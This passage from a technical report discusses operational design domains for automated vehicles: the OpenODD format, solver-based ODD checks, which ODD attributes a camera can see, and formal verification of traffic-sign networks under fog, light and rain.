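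ASAM (2025), an association that sets standards for automotive development and testing, released OpenODD 1.0.0, a common industry format for ODDs, on 3 April 2025. Bosch, Volkswagen and Britain's Met Office helped write it. OpenODD consists of a data model, which describes how taxonomies and rules fit together, and instructions for writing the model in several file formats. These include spreadsheets, ASAM's language for test scenarios, and YAML, a plain-text format of indented names and values. An engineer can define an ODD from separate modules that include or exclude conditions, and can describe the target and current operational domains in the same model. Volkswagen has begun to use the standard at MOIA America, an affiliate that works on autonomous vehicles, according to a 2026 report in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International on a talk by Volkswagen's Andreas Richter.

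*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) reports that the 2021 concept for OpenODD lets a writer choose the restrictive or permissive mode for the whole ODD or for single attributes. In the concept paper, ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive, but requires each ODD to have a yes-or-no boundary on every attribute in its taxonomy. The concept paper also specifies that a number without a unit is in SI units, so a speed limit of 40, meant as kilometres per hour, would be read as 40 metres per second, or 144 km/h.

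A file in YAML is readable by a machine but is not yet a logical formula. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, present a program that translates ODDs from YAML into SMT-LIB and passes the result to Z3, a logic solver. Their example is a parking assistant. Its ODD requires a parking area longer than 12 metres and on a curve. It excludes a surface with puddles or snow if the parking area is also on the hard shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. With ∨ for "or", the formula is

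length > 12 ∧ curve = true ∧ not ((surface = puddle ∨ surface = snow-covered) ∧ (location = on shoulder ∨ location = partly in lane)).

VeriODD uses Z3 to run two checks. The consistency check tests whether any values satisfy the ODD formula alone. If none do, the ODD contradicts itself. The situation check adds the current conditions, which in the example are a length of 13 metres, a curve, snow and a place on the shoulder. Z3 returns "unsat", meaning that no solution exists, so this situation is outside the ODD.

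Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 tests that compare the translator's output with the expected output. They also timed the program on between 10 and 5,000 situations, using one ODD with 6 variables and another with 1,000, and found that the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. VeriODD also worked as intended on confidential material from a car manufacturer, but it does not yet fully match the current OpenODD format. The tests can catch programming errors, but not errors in the ODD itself.

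Neither check would find the 2-millimetre radius. Straight roads still satisfy that ODD, so it is consistent, and even a solver restricted to bends could return a radius of 1 millimetre. VeriODD can print the values Z3 found, and reading a few of these solutions is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

The situation check also depends on complete data. If the current conditions leave out the parking area's location, Z3 can assign any location that makes the formula true, so "sat" means only that the vehicle could be inside the ODD. To establish that it is inside, an engineer can give Z3 the current conditions together with the negation of the ODD. If the answer is "unsat", no possible value of the missing data puts the vehicle outside.

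The predicates also depend on data types. The example declares length as a whole number, so "longer than 12 metres" means at least 13, and a length of 12.5 metres can't be represented. Surfaces are strings. If a sensor module wrote "snow covered" with a space instead of an underscore, and the parser accepted it, the value would match neither excluded surface and the snowy shoulder would count as inside the ODD.

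### An ODD for a speed-sign classifier

Consider an invented ODD for a network that reads speed-limit signs in Britain: A-roads with lanes at least 3.7 metres wide and curves with a radius of at least 500 metres, in daylight, with rain up to 10 mm/h, an MOR of at least 200 metres, air at 4 °C or warmer, and satellite positioning available. As predicates over a world state w, the conditions are as follows:

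| Condition | Predicate | What the value refers to |
|---|---|---|
| A-road | road(w) = A-road | the road's official classification |
| Lane width | width(w) ≥ 3.7 m | the lane the vehicle is in |
| Curve radius | curvature(w) ≤ 0.002 per metre | the centre line of that lane, at the vehicle |
| Daylight | light(w) > 2,000 lux | a horizontal surface at roof height |
| Rain | rain(w) ≤ 10 mm/h | the average at the vehicle over the last 60 seconds |
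| Fog | MOR(w) ≥ 200 m | the air between the vehicle and the sign |
| Temperature | temp(w) ≥ 4 °C | the air beside the vehicle, in shade |
| Satellite positioning | position(w) = true | the vehicle's receiver has a position from GPS, Galileo or GLONASS |

A world state is inside the ODD if all eight predicates are true:

ODD = {w in W : road(w) = A-road ∧ width(w) ≥ 3.7 m ∧ … ∧ position(w) = true}.

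The third predicate uses absolute curvature rather than radius because a straight road has zero curvature but no finite radius. The limit of 0.002 per metre is equivalent to a radius of 500 metres. The rain predicate depends on the last minute's rainfall, so each world state in W has to include that figure. The predicate limits only the average over that minute, so a single frame may show a much heavier burst.

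Suppose the vehicle is in a 3.8-metre lane on an A-road bend with an 800-metre radius. The light is 15,000 lux, the rain 4 mm/h, the MOR 900 metres and the air temperature 9 °C, and the receiver has a position. All eight predicates are true. If the vehicle then passes under a wide bridge and the light drops to 1,500 lux for a second, it has left the ODD, although SAE International would not count every brief change as an exit. A developer who wants to tolerate the drop has to add a duration, as with the two minutes of heavy rain.

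The example ODD allows everything else, including junctions, roadworks, parked lorries and dirty signs. The temperature limit does not exclude snow from the scene, because old snow can lie on the verge when the air is at 6 °C. "A-road" is a higher-level attribute, and ISO divides each road type into roads with and without active traffic management. The ODD therefore includes A-roads where electronic signs change the speed limit during the day, so the classifier has to read those signs too.

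With these choices made, the formula classifies every world state as inside or outside the ODD. Its variables describe the road, the air and the vehicle's receiver, not pixel values, so a verifier cannot yet use any of the eight predicates as an input constraint.

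## Finding the attributes that have no counterpart in the pixels

One of the eight predicates in the speed-sign ODD can never become a condition on pixels. When the vehicle's satellite receiver loses its position, the camera image does not change. Fog and lane width do change the image, but in very different ways. Before writing any constraints, an engineer therefore has to find out which route is open for each attribute:

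- **Formula:** an explicit equation links the attribute's value to pixel values, as for fog.
- **Camera geometry:** the attribute determines where points on the road appear in the image, as lane width does, and the equations of perspective give the constraint.
- **Generator:** the attribute visibly changes the image, but nobody can write the change as an equation, so a simulator or a learned image model has to produce the images.
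- **None:** the attribute can hold or fail while the image stays the same.

Here, an attribute has no counterpart in the pixels if, in ordinary driving, many images could come from either side of its limit. A little overlap between the two sides is normal near the limit and doesn't count.

The table applies this test to the attributes in Khastgir's list and to air temperature, which ISO lists as an attribute but Khastgir mentions only in a note. We assume the network receives a single colour frame from a forward-facing camera.

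| Branch | Attribute | Route | Limits and alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Geofenced areas, regions, traffic management zones | None | Map and position |
| | School zones | None, unless a sign is in view | Map and position |
| | Interference zones | None | Buildings and trees are visible, but the loss of signal is not |
| | Road type | None for the official class; generator for typical appearance | Map and position |
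| | Speed limit | None, unless a sign is in view | Map and position |
| | Curve radius, gradient, lane width, number of lanes | Camera geometry | Traffic can hide lanes |
| | Lane markings and road edge | Camera geometry for position; generator for type and wear | |
| | Lane type (bus, cycle, tram) | Generator | Hours of operation need a map and a clock |
| | Left-hand or right-hand traffic | Generator | An empty single-track road looks the same under either rule |
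| | Signs | Camera geometry for position; generator for appearance | A temporary sign may look like a permanent one |
| | Surface type and damage | Generator | |
| | Wet road, standing water, flooding, snow, mud, leaves | Generator | A mirage can look like water |
| | Icy road | None for clear ice | Road-surface sensor |
| | Junctions | Camera geometry for layout; generator for appearance | |
| | Bridges, tunnels, crossings, toll plazas | Generator | From on top, a bridge may look like any other road |
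| | Buildings, street lights, vegetation, roadworks | Generator | |
| Environment | Air temperature | None | Thermometer |
| | Wind | None | Wind gauge; moving branches give a hint over several frames |
| | Rainfall | Formula or generator for the visible effect; none for an average over time | Rain gauge |
| | Snowfall | Generator | |
| | Mist and fog | Formula | Needs the distance to each surface |
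| | Smoke, dust, ash, sea spray | Formula for the loss of visibility; often none for the kind of particle | Air-quality sensor |
| | Ambient light | Formula | Automatic exposure can make dusk as bright as noon, so the exposure setting is needed too |
| | Position of the sun | Generator | Clock and position also give it |
| | Cloud cover | Generator | Oktas count the whole sky, including the part behind the camera |
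| | Street lighting and headlamps | Generator | |
| | Links to other vehicles and roadside equipment | None | Radio |
| | Satellite positioning | None | Receiver |
| Dynamic elements | Density and type of road users | Generator | Covers visible road users only |
| | Absence of a type of road user | None | Other viewpoints |
| | Ambulances, police vehicles | Generator | Microphones for a siren out of view |
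| | Traffic volume and flow rate | None | Several frames |
| | The vehicle's own speed | None | Wheel sensors, or several frames |

### Why the image can stay the same

Radio links, satellite signals, wind and air temperature can change without altering a pixel, because they are not optical conditions. Some have visible clues. Khastgir's interference zones, for instance, are places where dense foliage or tall buildings, both of which a camera can record, may block the positioning signal. But a receiver can work among towers and fail on an open road next to a strong transmitter, so these clues only indicate that signal loss is more likely. These conditions need their own instruments. Extra camera frames help only with wind, and only if something in view can move.

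Other conditions are visible but look like something else. Black ice is a thin, clear film that lets the asphalt show through, so it looks like a wet road. The refractive index of ice is about 1.31 and that of water about 1.33, so a smooth surface of ice reflects 1.8% of the light that hits it head-on, compared with 2.0% for water. A small change in the lighting can cancel that difference. Yet an ODD can allow wet roads and exclude icy ones, as the Capri trial did. More camera frames of the same surface add little. An air thermometer helps, although the road can be colder than the air on a clear night. Near-infrared sensors are better, because ice and water absorb different wavelengths.

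A mirage, which Khastgir also lists as a surface condition, is easier to deal with. In a single frame its patch of sky looks like standing water, but over several frames it doesn't get closer the way a puddle would as the car drives forward.

Legal boundaries often leave no trace at all. In Wales the default speed limit on street-lit roads has been 20 mph since September 2023, whereas in England it is 30 mph. A photograph of a terraced street with lamp posts and no signs could come from either country. The same problem affects the A-road predicate in the speed-sign ODD, since many A-roads look just like B-roads. Extra frames might eventually include a sign, but the reliable solution is a map together with a position on it. (If the position comes from satellites, the map depends on another attribute that the camera can't settle.)

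Some attributes, such as the car's speed, take more than one frame to measure. Suppose a camera shows an object X metres to the side and Z metres ahead at 1,000 × X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, so that a post 3 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead appears at 150 pixels. A car at 30 m/s moves 3 centimetres during an exposure of a thousandth of a second, which shifts the post by about 0.2 pixels, so the frame is almost the same as one from a parked car. In a second frame a thirtieth of a second later, the car is one metre further on and the post has moved by about 8 pixels.

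Even two frames don't fully determine the speed. A car at 15 m/s that passes a post 1.5 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead produces the same shift, so the calculation also needs one known length, such as the camera's height above the road. It is simpler to measure the speed with a wheel-speed sensor.

Traffic flow and the 60-second rainfall average in the speed-sign ODD have the same difficulty. One frame can show the spacing between vehicles but not their speed, so it cannot determine the flow. At 20 vehicles per kilometre, 1,800 vehicles pass in an hour at 90 km/h, but only 600 pass at 30 km/h.

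The last difficulty is confirming that something is absent, as in Shakeri's condition "pedestrian present = false". A visible pedestrian refutes the condition, but an image with nobody in view doesn't establish it, because someone may be standing behind a parked van. "No pedestrian visible" can still serve as an input constraint. Every image from a street without pedestrians satisfies it, so it over-approximates the feasible input set. Earlier frames help if they show the person, and a roadside camera with a different angle may help more. A map can show where the law forbids pedestrians but not whether one is there.

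### When it is safe to drop an attribute

An attribute without a pixel-level counterpart does not always prevent a useful proof. What matters is whether the correct output depends on it.

Let A be the set of world states in which the attribute holds, and B the set of states that meet all the other conditions, so that the ODD is A ∩ B, the states that belong to both sets. Dropping the attribute replaces A ∩ B with B. Write F(A ∩ B) and F(B) for the arrays that the states in each set can produce. Since every state in A ∩ B is also in B,

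F(A ∩ B) ⊆ F(B).

F(B) is therefore an over-approximation, and a proof over it remains sound for the ODD.

For the speed-sign classifier, the correct answer to an image of a "50" sign is 50 whatever the road's official class, the air temperature or the state of the satellite receiver. An engineer can therefore drop three of the eight predicates, though not at the same cost:

- Dropping satellite positioning costs nothing, because the same images arise with and without a position.
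- Dropping the road class adds motorways and country lanes, so the network has to read signs there as well. A counterexample that looks like a motorway still deserves attention, since some A-roads look like motorways.
- Dropping the temperature limit adds scenes from hard winters, including signs with snow over the digits. No network can read those, so the engineer would have to require that the digits are visible. That condition is closer to what the classifier needs than a temperature limit is.

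What the network has to output determines whether that output depends on an attribute. Suppose the ODD covered Britain and France, and the network had to give the limit in km/h instead of the number on the sign. A red ring around "50" means 80 km/h in Britain and 50 km/h in France. From far enough away, the two signs can produce the same pixels, so the correct output would depend on the region.

### When one image needs two different outputs

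Now suppose that a network chooses the vehicle's speed from a single image, and that the car must be able to stop within the 50 metres of road it can see. Leaving out reaction time, the braking distance from speed v is v²/(2μg), where μ is the grip between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². The highest safe speed is therefore

v = √(2 × μ × 9.81 × 50).

A grip of 0.5, plausible for wet asphalt, gives 22.1 m/s, or about 80 km/h. A grip of 0.1, as on ice, gives 9.9 m/s, or about 36 km/h.

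Suppose the requirement also sets a minimum of 60 km/h on an ice-free motorway, so that the car does not obstruct traffic. The correct output is then between 60 and 80 km/h on the wet road and at most 36 km/h on the icy one. If both roads can produce the same array x, f(x) would have to lie in both ranges, which do not overlap. Every network is therefore wrong on at least one of the two roads. More training data, a larger network or a better verifier cannot change this, because f would still give only one output per input.

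The engineer has three options. One is to weaken the requirement. Without the 60 km/h minimum, a network that never exceeds 36 km/h is correct on both roads, but driving that slowly on a wet motorway is also dangerous.

Another option is to add an input. If the network also receives a reading from a road-surface sensor, the wet road and the icy road no longer produce the same input. For the verifier, the reading is one more number with a lower and an upper limit. A sensor that sometimes fails to distinguish ice from water reduces the overlap but does not remove it.

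The third is to exclude ice from the ODD. A speed between 60 and 80 km/h is then correct for every state that remains, and a proof is possible. But the proof assumes there is no ice, which cannot be verified from the image, so another device has to check for ice while the vehicle drives.

The verifier receives the same arrays whether or not the ODD excludes ice. An engineer could easily prove that the output is between 60 and 80 km/h for all of them and then mistakenly drop "no ice" from the written claim, as if that were as harmless as dropping satellite positioning was for the sign reader. The calculation would be correct, but the claim would now cover icy roads, where it is false.

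### What vision-language models can read from photographs

*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tests how well vision-language models can recognise ODD attributes without special training for the task. These models take an image and a written instruction and answer in text.

The researchers, several of them at Volkswagen, took part of ISO 34503's taxonomy and added finer concepts from their own field, for a total of 232: 96 scenery concepts, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 kinds of weather and 42 "trigger conditions", such as signs that are hard to read. They left out pedestrians, vehicles and other moving elements because specialised detectors already exist for them. They collected ten photographs of each concept from public sources, mostly daytime scenes from the European Union, Britain and the United States. They labelled each photograph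 with its most prominent concept and scored the model by recall, the share of photographs for which it named that concept.

GPT-4o's recall varied greatly with the wording of the instruction. With all 232 concepts in one list, recall was 0.40. It reached 0.73 with a separate instruction for each of the five categories that gave definitions and asked for brief reasoning. An instruction that first asked for the type of road, and then allowed only concepts that fit that type, reduced recall to 0.22. The researchers explain that an early mistake carries over into later answers. Reading an ODD from images in stages, starting with road type, is likely to cause the same problem.

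With the best instruction, the four models had the following recall:

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Trigger conditions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| All categories | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

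Maverick did well on signs and the broad layout of the road but less well on rare markings and small defects. Molmo had trouble with lane counts, damage and bad weather. The weather scores come from only 120 photographs, so Maverick's lead over Gemini on weather is a difference of about ten photographs.

Low recall may reflect a weakness in the model rather than missing information in the pixels, as with the traffic classifier on the Audi network. On the same photographs of trigger conditions, Molmo scored 0.26 and Gemini 0.72. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

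High recall is not evidence of a counterpart either, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose photographs that show each concept unambiguously. Such a collection cannot include a lost satellite signal, and its photographs of ice probably don't show the kind that looks like water. Second, recall ignores false alarms. A model that labelled every wet or icy road "icy" would have perfect recall on ice without being able to tell the two apart. Testing for a counterpart would require matched pairs of photographs, such as the same road wet and then covered in clear ice, in the same light.

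Ünal and colleagues did count false alarms in a second experiment, on Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street scenes with fewer and coarser categories. GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled elements, and 18% of its detections were wrong. Gemini found 98%, and 29% of its detections were wrong. In an ODD monitor, a false alarm can make the vehicle stop or hand over control unnecessarily, which is dangerous in dense traffic. The researchers conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a stand-alone ODD sensor in a vehicle, but good enough for work such as checking a route in advance, where a person can review the results.

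### The limits of a production system

The best-documented example on the road is DRIVE PILOT, the Level 3 motorway system that Mercedes-Benz sold for its S-Class and EQS saloons. Germany's motor transport authority gave it the world's first Level 3 type approval in 2021, and Nevada and California approved its use in 2023.

Mercedes-Benz has since withdrawn DRIVE PILOT from new cars. WardsAuto reported that the 2026 S-Class would instead have a Level 2 system, which requires the driver to keep watching the road, while the company worked on a faster Level 3 system for later. By November 2026 the plan had changed again. According to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), technology chief Jörg Burzer told journalists that Mercedes-Benz now intends to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. The Chinese news report adds that the revised EQS has also lost DRIVE PILOT, and attributes this to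 low use. BMW has also left Level 3 out of its revised 7 Series because of weak demand, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). DRIVE PILOT's conditions therefore matter mainly for cars already sold, but they remain a rare public example of a real ODD.

The most precise weather limit, an outside temperature above 4 °C, comes from TÜV Rheinland, the company that carried out the approval tests (*Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h*, 2024). The Mercedes-Benz owner's manual mentions only "low outside temperatures", which is too vague for a predicate. The manual also lists precipitation without an amount, whereas the permit from the California DMV, the state's motor vehicle agency, excludes heavy rain. These two documents don't make clear whether drizzle is inside the ODD.

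A camera cannot distinguish 3 °C from 5 °C. The sources do not explain the 4 °C limit, but ice is the likely reason. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) lists icing as an example of a road condition in which the system will not start. The limit replaces a condition that a camera can't reliably detect with one that a cheap thermometer can measure, and the margin above freezing allows for some roads being colder than the air. However, the limit excludes a dry road at 2 °C and could admit a frozen bridge at 5 °C. The car also has a road moisture sensor.

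Several other limits need equipment besides the camera:

- **Approved route:** The system works only inside a geofence on a high-definition map. The car finds its position in two independent ways, by satellite and by comparing signs, poles and guardrails with their places on the map. Cameras can contribute to the comparison, but only because the map exists.
- **Speed:** The limit in Germany rose from 60 to 95 km/h with a software update that, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024), required no new vehicle components. An image taken at 80 km/h was outside the ODD before the update and could be inside it afterwards.
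- **Emergency vehicles:** The car has microphones as well as cameras to detect them.
- **Connection:** The American manual, Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2022), requires an internet connection, and a hazard warning in the navigation system can also make DRIVE PILOT unavailable.

A camera can detect some of the remaining conditions fairly well, such as darkness, lane markings and a suitable vehicle in front.

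Some limits refer to the system instead of the world. One limit in the American supplement applies when the system "has detected one or more pedestrians on or close to the roadway". A person hidden behind a lorry doesn't trigger it, so the car can always determine whether the limit applies, but the network will still receive images from such scenes. California's permit excludes "weather conditions that are determined to impact performance of DRIVE PILOT". Turning this into a predicate on world states requires knowing how the system performs in each kind of weather, which the verification should establish.

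An engineer can drop the 4 °C limit for a network that finds lane lines, because the lines are in the same place at 3 °C. If the network chooses a following distance, the limit has to stay in the claim as an assumption, with a thermometer to check it, because stopping distance depends on ice that the camera may not show.

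## Writing constraints for fog, light and rain

The fog condition is the easiest part of the speed-sign ODD to translate. It requires a meteorological optical range (MOR) of at least 200 metres between the vehicle and the sign, and MOR already describes how much light gets through the air. The limits on daylight and rain determine much less of the image.

### From the MOR to pixel values

Uniform fog removes the same fraction of a light beam in every metre. After d metres, the fraction left, or transmission, is

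t = exp(−b × d),

where b is the attenuation per metre. By definition, 5% of the beam is left after one MOR, so exp(−b × MOR) = 0.05, and therefore

b = ln 20 / MOR ≈ 3.00 / MOR.

For an MOR of 200 metres, b is about 0.015 per metre. A camera 50 metres from a sign then receives 47% of the light it would receive from the sign in clear air (t = 0.473).

Droplets in front of the sign also scatter daylight into the lens. Let h be the colour of fog so thick that nothing shows through it. A thin layer of fog at distance s adds h × b × exp(−b × s) per metre of thickness, and all the layers between the camera and the sign add up to h × (1 − t). If a pixel has the value c in clear air, its value in fog is

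x = t × c + (1 − t) × h.

With a haze colour of 0.8, the value of a black digit rises from 0.10 to 0.47 and that of its white background rises from 0.70 to 0.75, so the contrast between them falls from 0.60 to 0.28.

This is Koschmieder's formula, the standard fog model that Ghalan and colleagues abandoned. Besides the MOR, an engineer needs a clear image of the scene and the distance to the surface in every pixel. A proof therefore covers only foggy versions of scenes that somebody has photographed or rendered. The fog must also have the same density and colour throughout, which is a poor assumption at night, when headlamps light up the fog near the car. Khastgir warns that visibility applies directly only to sensors that work at wavelengths people can see, so an infrared camera needs its own value of b.

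The formula adds up amounts of light, but most cameras store compressed values that give dark tones more of the scale. In sRGB, a common encoding, a light level of 0.2 becomes a stored value of 0.48. If a surface with that light level is 50 metres away in fog with an MOR of 200 metres and a haze light level of 0.8, the correct stored value is 0.75, but applying the formula directly to stored values gives 0.71. The error is about ten of the 256 brightness levels, more than the 8/255 that robustness research often uses as the maximum perturbation.

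On a flat sign, every pixel is at nearly the same distance, so a single number t describes the fog and each pixel value changes linearly with t. Distances vary in a view of a whole road, and the transmission at 25 metres is the square root of the transmission at 50 metres, so the two are not linearly related. A verifier that accepts only linear relations therefore needs an over-approximation. For every MOR from 200 metres upwards, the transmission at 25 metres, plotted against the transmission at 50 metres, is at most 0.015 above the straight line between its two extreme values, so a band of that width above the line contains every value.

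The blends that Ghalan and colleagues used instead do not follow this curve. Suppose the foggy image has an MOR of 200 metres. An equal blend of the foggy and clear images matches an MOR of about 490 metres for a surface 50 metres away, but about 930 metres for a surface 200 metres away, so no uniform fog could produce it.

A fog coefficient labelled with a visibility also needs checking. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a test of vision-language driving models, pairs a scattering coefficient of 0.3 with visibility of about 500 metres and 0.7 with about 100 metres. The coefficient is inversely proportional to MOR, so reducing visibility to a fifth requires five times the coefficient, or 1.5, not 0.7. An engineer should calculate the coefficient from the MOR in the ODD instead of relying on such labels.

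### DeepCert and the hazy traffic signs

The best-documented proof with this type of constraint is from 2021. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, wrote haze as

xᵢ = (1 − e) × cᵢ + e × h,

where e is a haze density between 0 and 1. This is the fog formula with e = 1 − t and one density for the whole image. They did not connect e to metres of visibility.

They gave the verifier Marabou four constraints. Here y is the list of output scores, k is the correct class and p is the greatest density to check:

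- y = f(x), so the scores are the network's output for the image x.
- 0 ≤ e ≤ p.
- xᵢ = (1 − e) × cᵢ + e × h for every number in the image.
- yⱼ ≥ yₖ for at least one wrong class j.

If Marabou proves that no values satisfy all four constraints, the network classifies the image correctly at every density up to p. Otherwise, Marabou returns a density at which the network misclassifies the image. Since c and h are fixed numbers, the third constraint is linear in e.

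Paterson and colleagues extended Marabou to accept this constraint. An engineer can instead use an unmodified verifier by adding a layer in front of the network. The layer's only input is e, its weights are h − cᵢ and its biases are cᵢ, so it outputs the hazy image. The combined network has one input instead of 3,072, and even version 1.0 of VNN-LIB can express a limit on that input.

The researchers trained six classifiers on 32 × 32 colour images of seven German speed-limit signs. In ordinary tests, the network with the highest accuracy on clear images (98.8%) was less accurate than a similar one at haze densities above about 0.7. They ran formal verification on the two smallest networks, 1A and 1B (81.6% and 84.7% accurate), using 30 images of one class of sign. For each image, they used bisection to narrow down the lowest haze density that caused an error. They also found the smallest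 L-infinity radius at which the network could fail.

The table gives the published results for six images. The MOR values are converted from these results using MOR = 50 × ln 20 / (−ln(1 − e)), which assumes every sign was 50 metres away. A lower MOR means the network withstands thicker fog.

| Image | 1A: L-infinity radius | 1A: haze density | 1A: MOR | 1B: L-infinity radius | 1B: haze density | 1B: MOR |
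|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.623 | 154 m | 0.006 | 0.525 | 201 m |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 250 m | 0.002 | 0.225 | 588 m |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 167 m | 0.006 | 0.752 | 107 m |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.830 | 85 m | 0.010 | 0.654 | 141 m |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 104 m | 0.010 | 0.713 | 120 m |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 105 m | 0.010 | 0.810 | 90 m |

For a sign 50 metres away, the speed-sign ODD's MOR limit of 200 metres corresponds to a density of 0.527. Network 1A therefore fails inside the ODD only on image 114, while 1B fails on image 114 and, very narrowly, on image 4. If the sign in image 4 were 49 metres away, the limit would be a density of 0.520, and 1B would pass. At 25 metres, every MOR in the table would halve. Any claim based on such a proof therefore has to include the assumed distance.

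A network can pass at high haze densities without being able to read the sign. At a density of 1, the image is one solid colour, and both larger convolutional networks assigned it to the same speed-limit class. Their accuracy on signs of that class hardly fell as the haze increased. An engineer can avoid such misleading passes by giving the network a "cannot read" output and requiring it for images in which no sign is visible.

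For all 30 traffic-sign images, testing found the same threshold as verification. A proof is still useful because testing can miss failures, as it did for an image of a truck in a separate experiment with everyday objects. The network first misclassified the truck as a car at a density of 0.0723, was right again at 0.18, and failed again at 0.365. Testing found only the failure at 0.365 because its search method assumed that a network that is right at one density is also right at all lower ones.

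### Why a box around the foggy images is too loose

The L-infinity radii in the table range from 0.002 to 0.010, or about 0.5 to 2.5 brightness levels. The fog in the 50-metre example changes a black digit by 0.37, which is 37 times the largest radius. The two measures can also rank the networks differently. On image 4, network 1B has the larger radius, but 1A withstands more haze.

Another option is to draw a box around the set of foggy images, giving each pixel its own lowest and highest value. For example, a shaded sign might have digits at 0.2 and a background at 0.4, with a haze colour of 0.8. At any MOR of 200 metres or more, the digits range from 0.2 to 0.516 and the background from 0.4 to 0.611. In real fog the background is always lighter than the digits, by at least 0.095, but the box also includes images where it is darker.

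The box loses this relation because it lets each pixel on the face of the sign independently take any value between 0.4 and 0.516. It therefore contains a blank grey sign, as well as a sign that reads "80" instead of "50" at a contrast of 0.116. The false number is easier to see than the true one is in the thickest permitted fog, so a network that reads signs properly cannot pass this check.

Experiments with blur had the same result. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, reimplemented an older method that lets each pixel vary between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. On four benchmarks, it proved no properties, even for 3 × 3 pixel neighbourhoods. When one number controlled the blur of the whole image, the same verifier proved 32 of 50 cases on the largest network for every strength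 of 3 × 3 blur, and found real failures in the other 18.

### Light, exposure and contrast

The daylight condition, more than 2,000 lux on a horizontal surface, does not fix the value of any pixel, because what the camera records also depends on its settings. For a given lens and aperture, and before any compression, a pixel's value is roughly proportional to

illuminance × reflectance × exposure time × gain,

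up to the maximum that the sensor can record. (Gain is electronic amplification.)

Most cameras adjust their exposure automatically to keep the average brightness about the same. If the light falls from 15,000 to 2,000 lux, the camera can expose each frame for 7.5 times as long and record the same values, but with more motion blur. For example, if the exposure lengthens from 0.5 to 3.75 milliseconds, a post 3 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead of a car moving at 30 m/s smears across about 0.8 pixels instead of 0.1. Once the exposure time reaches its limit, the camera raises the gain, which also amplifies noise. To translate the lux limit, an engineer therefore has to model the exposure control, or fix or record its settings.

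The usual brightness constraint multiplies the whole image by one factor a, so that xᵢ = a × cᵢ with a in some range. This is a reasonable model of wrong exposure, such as when a car has just entered a tunnel and the camera has not yet adjusted. *Lost in Fog* uses factors of 0.4 for tunnel entry and 1.6 for direct sun glare. The constraint is linear in a, apart from the cut-off at 1. It does not describe night, because a single factor cannot brighten some pixels and darken others. Ghalan and colleagues observed that when the sun sets in CARLA, the car's headlights come on and brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker.

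A single factor is also inaccurate in daylight, because the light on each surface changes by a different amount as the sun moves. With the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, a vertical sign that faces it receives nearly six times as much direct sunlight as the same area of flat road. At 60 degrees, the sign receives a little over half as much as the road. The ratio between their pixel values changes by a factor of about ten, whatever the exposure.

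Shadows are harder still to constrain. When the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre tree casts a 57-metre shadow, which can cross the lane while the tree is far outside the image. In the study by Ghalan and colleagues, low sun changed the images of the arterial road more than fog or night did. The whole road lay in the shadow of the terrain, with no artificial light to compensate. Glare depends on the sun's angle, reflections inside the lens and dirt on the glass. An ODD can give the sun's elevation and direction in degrees, but an engineer needs a renderer to turn those angles into shadows and glare.

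Contrast is another common stand-in for lighting. Paterson and colleagues define a contrast change of strength e as

x = (c − 0.5e) / (1 − e),

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. It makes dark areas darker and light areas lighter, which is their model for a scene whose range of brightness is too great for the camera. They only tested this change and did not verify it. The division by 1 − e looks like an obstacle, but substituting g = 1/(1 − e) turns the formula into

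x = 0.5 + g × (c − 0.5),

which is linear in g. A verifier can handle the cut-offs with ReLUs, so an engineer could add this constraint to a proof in much the same way as haze. The strength g is a property of the image, however, and no lux value or sun angle corresponds to it.

### Rain and snow

The speed-sign ODD allows rain up to 10 mm/h. A rain gauge measures only the volume of water, but the image depends on the size and number of the drops. Khastgir notes that the effect of rain on a vehicle's systems may depend on how the water is divided among drop sizes. Drops 2 mm across have eight times the volume of 1 mm drops and fall about 1.6 times as fast. At the same rainfall rate, rain made of 1 mm drops therefore has about 13 times as many drops in the air as rain made of 2 mm drops, and it blocks about three times as much light. A heavy shower and steady drizzle from a weather front can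 produce different images at the same gauge reading.

Rain changes the image in several ways:

- **A veil over distant objects.** Far-off drops merge into a haze, which the fog formula describes reasonably well. If the ODD also sets a minimum MOR during rain, the engineer can reuse the fog constraint for this part.
- **Streaks.** A 2-millimetre drop falls about 6 millimetres during an exposure of a thousandth of a second and ten times as far during a hundredth. The length of a streak therefore depends on the camera as well as on the rain.
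- **Drops on the lens or windscreen.** Each drop bends light like a small lens and distorts the part of the picture behind it. How many there are depends on the wipers and the last few seconds of driving.
- **Wet surfaces.** Wet asphalt is darker and reflects lamps and sky. It stays wet after the rain has stopped, when the rainfall is 0 mm/h.

Existing rendering models simulate falling particles, trace light through drops on glass and give road surfaces a reflective layer. But engineers lack a short formula that converts rainfall in mm/h to pixel values. Even a perfect renderer would need the position and size of each drop, which means thousands of unknowns, whereas fog has one. Ghalan and colleagues left rain out of their study because CARLA's rain includes an element that changes randomly over time, which a blend of two images can't represent.

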